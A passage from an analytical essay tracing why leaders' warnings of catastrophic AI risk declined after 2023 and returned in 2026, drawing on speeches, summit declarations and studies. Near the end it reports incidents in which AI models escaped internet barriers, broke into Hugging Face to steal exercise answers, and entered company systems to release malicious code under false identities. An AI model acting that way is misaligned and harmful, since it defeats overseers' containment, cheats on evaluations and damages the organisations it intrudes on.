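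Emmanuel Macron's position changed less over those years. In December 2023, he warned that Europe might regulate things it would no longer produce or invent. DFRLab reported that at the 2025 Paris summit he promised to simplify European rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world". He offered France's nuclear electricity to attract data centres, with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", according to the Associated Press's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

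Macron was already worried about falling behind in 2023, so his Paris speech is poor evidence that competition had replaced an earlier fear of catastrophe. The clearer change came in November 2026, when he hosted the meeting that produced a declaration on misalignment and loss of control. A jointly signed text can't prove what he privately believed, but he chose to hold a meeting about safety.

### New speakers or changed minds

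General safety terms fell 63%, from 12.6 per 1,000 words in the two British and American speeches from 2023 combined to 4.7 in the two from 2025. Explicit and mechanism terms fell from ten to none. No one spoke in both years, so if the speaker is defined as the person rather than the office, this whole fall is a turnover effect.

The leaders who can be followed over time mostly support that reading:

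| Speaker | Earlier position | Later position | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | Peril and potential, 2023 | Risks, safeguards and American leadership, 2025 | Added competition, kept the warning |
| Vance | Suspicion of incumbents, 2024 | The same argument, 2025 | Little |
| Starmer | Binding rules promised, 2024 | Test before regulating, 2025 | Softer on regulation |
| Von der Leyen | Extinction statement, 2023 | Action and leadership, 2025 | Dropped the emphasis on danger |
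| Macron | Fear of overregulation, 2023 | Simpler rules, 2025 | Little |

Most of the decline in leaders' warnings therefore probably came from new people taking office, and a smaller part from people changing their emphasis. These are well-known speeches, not a random sample, so they can't support an exact division. Turnover didn't make a decline inevitable, since Vance and Starmer could have repeated their predecessors' warnings.

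Warnings about catastrophic risk would probably have declined less if the leaders of 2023 had all stayed in office, but Biden's farewell address and von der Leyen's Paris speech suggest that talk of competition would still have grown.

### A study of company leaders

Pérez-Urbina found more evidence of individuals changing, but he studied AI executives and investors, not officials. He began with 32 written texts and analysed 14, two each by Altman, Amodei, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja. The texts date from 2017 to 2025, and each has at least 750 words.

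He used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language reflects and reinforces power. He labelled sentences that expressed or questioned excessive faith in technology, as well as writers' responses to concerns, and converted the labels into weighted scores per 1,000 words. For instance, six sentences presenting technology as the driver of progress in a 2,000-word text would give a rate of three per 1,000 words, and a weight of two would make the score six.

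Five of the seven leaders became more favourable to what Pérez-Urbina calls techno-supremacy between their two texts. The score for Pichai, who runs Google, went from slightly critical in 2020 to strongly favourable in 2025. The most favourable and the most critical texts both date from late 2023 onwards, so the leaders' views also grew further apart.

In the section "From Safety to Action", Pérez-Urbina connects this change with technical breakthroughs, investment and rivalry with China. He also suggests that the prominence of safety warnings in early 2023 provoked a backlash among executives. This is plausible, but the scores can't be used to test it because they measure faith in technology, not how often someone mentions catastrophe. A writer with great faith in technology could still fear that AI might kill everyone.

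The change over time is also uncertain. If each author were equally likely to move in either direction, at least five of the seven would become more favourable about 23% of the time. Where possible, Pérez-Urbina chose two different types of text by each author, such as a blog post and a newspaper article. This gave him a broader view of each person's writing but makes the earlier and later texts harder to compare.

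Amodei's first text was his prepared remarks on Anthropic's safety policy for the Bletchley summit, and his second was an essay on how AI could improve the world. Pérez-Urbina warns that differences between such texts may reflect audience and purpose rather than a change in belief. He published his coding rules and weights, so others can repeat the work, but he reports no second coder. The study leaves out influential figures such as Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis because it excludes social media posts and includes spoken remarks only if they were also published as blog posts or opinion articles.

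### Autumn 2026 and the Trump–Xi summit

Company leaders' language had changed again by September 2026. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown, though he warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. Sixteen months earlier, Altman had asked senators for infrastructure and light regulation. Now his company also slowed some of its work, and he wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

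Trump's own remarks changed less. In Ireland that month, he told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins", and played down the need for a slowdown. Chinese President Xi Jinping said during his visit to Washington on 24 September that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". China had used much the same wording in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, so Xi was restating an existing concern.

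The two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to call the technology "super intelligence". A further exchange was planned for November. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy specialist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that competition made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

Within a week of Xi's visit, Trump signed the Accord, which calls for AI companies to monitor alignment and prevent unintended hacking. His speeches now differed in emphasis from his official texts, so a count of his public remarks alone would miss much of the return of safety language in Washington.

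## How deep the agreement of 2023 was

If leaders' warnings declined mostly because new people took office, their predecessors may have shared a real conviction about catastrophic risk, or they may only have accepted the same sentences for a few months. It was hard to tell which at the time, even for people who were there. Marcus (2025), in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, recalled the Senate hearing of May 2023, where he testified beside Altman, as a day when nearly everybody seemed "to be on the same page". But the apparent agreement was about the need to regulate AI. At the hearing itself, Marcus complained that they had hardly talked about long-term risk.

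### Five tests of depth

Governments can agree widely but vaguely, or sincerely but without giving anything up. A single verdict of "deep" or "shallow" would obscure these differences, so this section applies five tests.

| Test | What a deep agreement would look like | What official wording can show |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Most governments that matter for AI share the view | Who accepted a text, not who believed it |
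| Content | They fear the same outcomes | A good deal, because texts list the harms |
| Cost | They spend money, accept limits or give up an advantage | Only what they promised |
| Durability | New governments keep the view | Whether the words survived, not whether the work did |
| Sincerity | Leaders believe in private what they say in public | Almost nothing |

The wording of official statements is good evidence only of what governments said. A new government can repeat an inherited phrase without believing it, or drop the phrase and keep funding the research. To judge what the agreement demanded of governments, how durable it was and whether they meant it, a reader needs to look at budgets, laws and how leaders behaved when a warning was inconvenient.

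The number of countries behind the Bletchley Declaration can overstate how deep the agreement was. Counting all EU members, the declaration represented 49 countries, about a quarter of the UN's membership but more than half of the world's population. These countries agreed only on a statement. The next day, a much smaller group of allies agreed on action, with leading AI companies agreeing to let government agencies test their new models before and after release. Out-Law News reported that this arrangement covered only ten countries and the EU, and not China.

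### The case for a shallow agreement

The argument that governments never agreed on much has five premises:

1. Bletchley's strongest warning was brief and sat beside wording in favour of innovation.
2. The signatories disagreed about which harms came first.
3. They made voluntary commitments that cost them little.
4. Their national priorities were economic throughout.
5. The warnings faded as soon as governments and summit hosts changed.

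If all five premises are true, the governments in 2023 probably accepted wording that Britain had drafted and that few of them would have written themselves. However, some of the premises are stronger than others.

The Bletchley Declaration uses "catastrophic" once in more than 1,100 words, but a warning's length is weak evidence of how seriously people meant it. A short sentence that both the United States and China would accept may have taken more agreement than a long one written among allies. The declaration also asks countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and in the copy reprinted by IT-Online it promotes AI's part in sustainable growth and in closing the development gap. The Paris Declaration of November 2026, which names loss of control, also opens with economic progress. These passages show only that governments wanted the benefits of AI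 too, which none of them had denied.

There is better evidence that governments had different harms in mind. In a speech in London on the day the summit opened, Harris widened "safety" to include harms to pensioners and prisoners. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of technology, told the summit that AI must always remain under human control. Courthouse News reported that he also said every country, whatever its size or strength, has a right to use AI, and that he wanted its benefits to reach developing countries. The British hosts announced a broad remit for their institute. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Multi-nation agreement seeks cooperation on development of 'frontier' AI tech*, it ran from bias and misinformation to "the most unlikely but extreme risk", humanity losing control of AI completely.

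People can agree that a danger deserves joint action without ranking it first. The extinction statement itself called only for treating the danger as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But ranking matters when someone has to choose what goes on a two-day agenda. Because each signatory could find its own main concern in the Bletchley text, France could build the next full summit around other subjects without contradicting anything it had signed.

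**Low cost.** Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, counted seven jurisdictions with a safety institute or something close to one a year after Bletchley. They found that the institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan had no regulatory powers. Their figures for funding were modest:

| Jurisdiction | Funding for the institute or its equivalent |
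|---|---|
| Britain | £100 million until 2030 |
| United States | $10 million for 2024/25 |
| EU | €46.5 million to set up its AI Office |
| Canada | C$50 million |
| Singapore | $37 million, granted in 2022 to a body that later took on the role |
| Japan, France | Unclear |

Canada's C$50 million for safety was about 2% of a C$2.4 billion package, most of which was for computing power. The American figure is small even for a research programme.

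The joint agreement was shallow in that it required little of its members, though some of them separately did more. Biden's order obliged developers to report their safety tests, and the EU's AI Act put binding duties on the makers of the most capable models. Voluntary access was also useful, because an institute without legal powers depends on companies' goodwill to see unreleased models. Araujo and colleagues note that the institutes' closeness to companies was productive but might affect their impartiality.

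Language about economic competition was common in national AI strategies from 2017 to 2025. Because these economic priorities stayed steady, they can't by themselves explain why warnings of catastrophic risk rose in 2023 and then fell. They do help explain why the warnings were easy to abandon, because a minister who dropped the warnings still had a complete AI policy.

The claim that the agreement faded at the first change of host or government is partly false. South Korea took over as host in May 2024, with Britain's help, and the ministers who met there described the dangers in more detail than those at Bletchley had. After Labour won the British election that July, its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was as blunt as anyone in Sunak's government had been. In his commentary for RUSI, Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Kyle as saying that losing control of advanced AI, particularly artificial general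 intelligence, "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

Kyle's statement meets the full definition of catastrophic-risk language, and it came from a government whose prime minister launched his main AI plan without saying what might go wrong. The American change of government and the French summit fit the premise much better. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet report in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that banners in the summit's main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

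### Swedish opinion pages before the summit

Most of the evidence about 2023 comes from Britain and the United States, where leaders were preparing a summit or an executive order. Sweden was not among the 28 states at Bletchley and was represented only through the EU, so its public debate gives some idea of how far worry about catastrophic risk had spread.

For *Setting the AI Agenda*, six researchers studied opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers. They found 318 articles published between January 2000 and 25 October 2023, a week before the summit, that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence". They read each one and kept the 74 that were about AI.

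Three of the researchers, trained in economics, computer science and political science, removed the writers' names and divided these articles among themselves. They sorted each article by whether its core argument, rather than a passing mention, concerned long-term risk, short-term risk or no risk. Long-term risk meant hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence, while short-term risk meant a concrete, current problem, such as racial bias in police facial recognition.

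| Writers | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| All writers | 11 | 31 | 32 |

Only eleven of the articles (15%) argued mainly about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of them. No politicians or computer scientists wrote any of the eleven. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, articles on short-term risk increased much more than articles on long-term risk.

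The researchers attribute only 14 of the 74 articles to politicians, so the absence of long-term articles among them could be chance. If the eleven long-term articles had been spread at random among the 74, a group of 14 would have included none about 8% of the time. The breakdown by risk covers only 12 of the politicians' articles, which raises the figure to 12%. As far as the researchers report, only one person read each article, so we don't know how often two readers would have agreed.

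Opinion articles don't necessarily show what politicians feared, but if Swedish politicians had shared a strong conviction about catastrophe in 2023, some of it would probably have reached the newspapers. That September, von der Leyen read the extinction statement to the European Parliament. Neither her speech nor the EU's endorsement of the Bletchley text is evidence that 27 national governments held the same view.

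### The case for something deeper

Those who think the agreement was more substantial rely less on what leaders said. They can point out that the institutions founded in 2023 outlasted the governments that set them up, that later texts were more specific, and that strong wording returned in 2026.

The institutions are the best evidence of how deep the agreement was. The leaders in Seoul launched a network of safety institutes so that, according to the UK Government's announcement, the institutes could share information about models' "limitations, capabilities and risks". The network still existed more than two years later, and the version of the Paris Declaration in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) recognises its role in making test results comparable. By then its name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,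 Evaluation and Science, no longer included the word "safety".

The International AI Safety Report also continued. At Bletchley, governments had set up a panel of scientists to summarise the evidence on risks. The panel presented an interim version in Seoul and a full report before the 2025 Paris summit, and published a second edition in February 2026. The French hosts did little with the report at the Paris summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, wrote for RUSI that they confined discussion of it to a back room, while researchers used hotels around the city to present work on new security threats.

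An institution can survive for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. Officials defend their budgets, a testing centre is useful for ordinary cybersecurity, and closing a small body saves little money. Survival is evidence of belief in the danger only where a new government had a reason and an opportunity to end the work, and kept the part that makes sense only if the danger is real. Britain offers fairly good evidence by that standard, because its renamed institute kept studying loss of control under a different party. The American evidence is weaker. Trump could easily have closed the institute when he revoked Biden's order, and he didn't, but his officials mainly kept the work on misuse and on Chinese models.

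Officials were more specific about the dangers at Seoul, which shows that they had kept thinking about them after the leaders went home. The unfinished thresholds support the objection that detail means little if nobody acts on it. But ministers who only wanted to sound concerned did not need to describe a model that deceives its overseers and copies itself without permission. That description probably came from scientific advisers who took the possibility seriously.

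The return of strong wording in 2026 is the most visible evidence that the agreement of 2023 was deep, but also the easiest to explain in another way. By then models had become far more capable and some had caused incidents, which would have given even leaders who had never worried before a reason to start.

A government's return to catastrophic-risk language after serious incidents is, on its own, weak evidence that it was convinced of the danger in 2023. Suppose a government was equally likely to have been convinced or unconvinced that year, and that after such incidents a convinced government would issue a warning 90% of the time and an unconvinced one 75% of the time. A warning would then raise the probability that the government had been convinced all along from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.75), or about 55%. The percentages are invented, but the result will be similar whenever the incidents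 were alarming enough to move both kinds of government.

### What leaders gave as their reasons in 2026

The leaders who signed September's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models gave the recent incidents as one reason for it. Another was that leading scientists and executives were warning that development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks", according to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland.

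In the Finnish announcement, the country's president said that the heads of the largest American AI companies had been warning in the preceding weeks about the direction of their own companies. The announcement also cited the UN secretary-general, who listed uncontrolled AI as one of three existential risks to humanity, along with the climate and inequality crises.

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, described the incidents more exactly in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), where he explained why France had called a meeting of the UN Security Council on AI for 23 September. He wrote that between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models had escaped the barriers meant to keep them off the internet, then broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to steal the answers to the exercise they were working on. He added that versions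 of Anthropic's Claude had entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities.

Barrot concluded that models could act outside their designers' intended limits and that this was a real threat. He also complained that the companies had promised to make their models more secure. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that Amodei told the council at the meeting that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole".

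Macron's explanation in November was shorter but similar. "As we have already seen", he wrote, AI posed real risks to collective security (Open Magazine, *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*). Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, gave a broader list that month, with a mixture of risks similar to Harris's. Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026) summarised it as economic, biohazard, democratic and human dignity risks.

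Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, gave a political reason in an interview reported in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026). Asked what an appeal would change, he conceded the point but said that countries like Norway had little choice except diplomacy. He said that a few companies in a few countries controlled the most advanced research.

These reasons are mostly about the summer of 2026. Leaders may choose an incident as their public reason because it is easy to defend, but governments in Helsinki, Oslo and Paris all referred to the same kind of event and did so within months of it. That supports the objection that the return was a response to something new.

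The list of countries that supported the Call also suggests that governments were not simply waiting for a chance to repeat what they had believed since 2023. If they had been, the original signatories would probably have led. But Norway and Finland, which wrote the Call, were not among the 28 states at Bletchley, and neither were eight of the other countries that supported it at the launch. In February 2025 Karianne Tung, then Norway's digital minister, said, "I want to accelerate the use of artificial intelligence in Norway" (Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI*, 2025). Jonas Gahr Støre was prime minister both then and when he launched the Call.

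The earlier agreement remained useful, whatever the leaders of 2023 had privately thought. In the Paris Declaration, the signatories named the companies' Seoul commitments and the G7's Hiroshima process among the foundations of their work, but not Bletchley. Governments that became worried in 2026 could build on tests, contacts and vocabulary that others had developed in 2023 and 2024.

### Changed minds, changed speakers or changed incentives

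Warnings could have declined because leaders came to think catastrophe less likely, because other people replaced them, or because voicing the worry began to do leaders more harm than good. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Evidence to look for | Changed minds | Changed speakers | Changed incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person over time | Warns less in every setting | Warns about as much as before | Warns less where a warning is costly |
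| Safety research | Shrinks | Depends on the successor | Continues with less publicity |
| A later return of warnings | Follows new evidence | Follows new leaders | Follows a change in what voters, companies or allies want |

The idea that leaders changed their minds explains the years of decline poorly. A leader who had stopped fearing loss of control could have said why, for instance that researchers had found a way to prevent it, but the prominent speeches of 2025 contain no such argument. Von der Leyen presented safety as something earlier summits had dealt with, but she also said that models might soon approach human reasoning, which gives little reason to worry less. Anne Bouverot dismissed catastrophic risks as science fiction, but nothing suggests that she had ever believed in them. New evidence explains the return of catastrophic-risk language in 2026 much better than it explains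 the earlier decline.

Changes in who spoke for the government explain the decline in catastrophic-risk language in Washington and London well. Biden kept warning of the risks until he left office, and Vance had been suspicious of regulation before he became vice president. Such changes explain much less of the language's return in 2026, because Trump, Macron and Støre had all been in office when their governments were writing mainly about adoption and growth. New prime ministers might help to explain why Canada and the Netherlands signed the Paris Declaration that November, but not why France and Norway did.

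In the US Senate, concern about AI risk also returned among members who were already in office. In September 2026 Ted Cruz, who had chaired the "Winning the AI Race" hearing, was negotiating a bipartisan safety bill with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the talks, the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. Josh Hawley, who had helped lead the May 2023 hearing, was preparing to investigate OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack.

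Cruz may have changed his mind, but elections were also two months away and the industry now wanted a law. OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements, sixteen months after Altman had praised light regulation. Negotiating a bill is not the same as warning of catastrophe, and Cruz may have wanted a single national law for other reasons.

Marcus's account of Washington in 2025 also fits the incentives explanation. He wrote that officials "aren't worrying out loud" about AI any more, so they may still worry privately, and that the administration's opposition to regulation had drowned out senators such as Hawley. Hawley's investigation in 2026 suggests that his concern had lasted. Similarly, Kyle in Britain could describe losing control of AI as catastrophic even though the government's main speech on AI was about growth.

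Altman is the hardest person to judge. Marcus concluded that he had probably been wrong to believe what Altman told the Senate in 2023. His best evidence is that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman was asking Congress for regulation. But a company can sincerely want one law and dislike another. Altman had also called superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity's existence in early 2015, before OpenAI existed or he had any product to regulate. He may have believed in the danger throughout and still adjusted his requests to each audience. His record shows that the public requests of 2023 were unreliable as promises, but it doesn't show what he privately feared.

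Britain, at least, also had an incentive to issue warnings in 2023 and 2024. At the time of the Seoul summit, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, boasted that Britain had "spearheaded the global movement on AI safety" and spoke of "Capitalising on this leadership" (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*). A country with few giant AI companies could gain influence by leading on safety. Once the United States had a president who disliked the subject, leading on it could cause friction with an ally.

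By 2026 Norway, Finland and Canada had found a similar opportunity. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal report (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), describes how Norway's Støre texted Canada's Carney about the plan and Carney agreed within ten minutes. Støre contrasted leaders who take responsibility with an American president who, he said, cared only about "beating China in the competition". The governments that spoke first had less to lose from limits on frontier companies than the United States or China, which fits the incentives explanation.

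That explanation also has a weakness, because people can find an incentive for almost anything after the fact. It is more convincing when somebody has used it to predict an event, and Ó hÉigeartaigh came close to doing so in early 2025. He admitted that he and many colleagues had underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing, and he suggested that a major incident might make AI risk prominent again. Both the incidents and the warnings came in 2026. But his forecast fits a real change of mind just as well, since an incident is also evidence of danger.

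China's standards committee wrote more about loss of control over AI in 2024 and 2025, while the country was competing hard with the United States, so competition does not always suppress warnings. It seems to do so mainly where politicians have come to see caution as a concession to the rival, as many in Washington had by 2025.

The arrival of new speakers best explains the fall in catastrophic-risk language, though changed incentives affected some of those who stayed. Its return owes more to the incidents, which gave leaders new evidence and made old worries easier to voice. None of this required governments to give up competing. Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported that on 3 December 2026, less than a month after hosting the Paris meeting on safety, Macron urged Europe to invest faster in AI to keep up with the United States and China.
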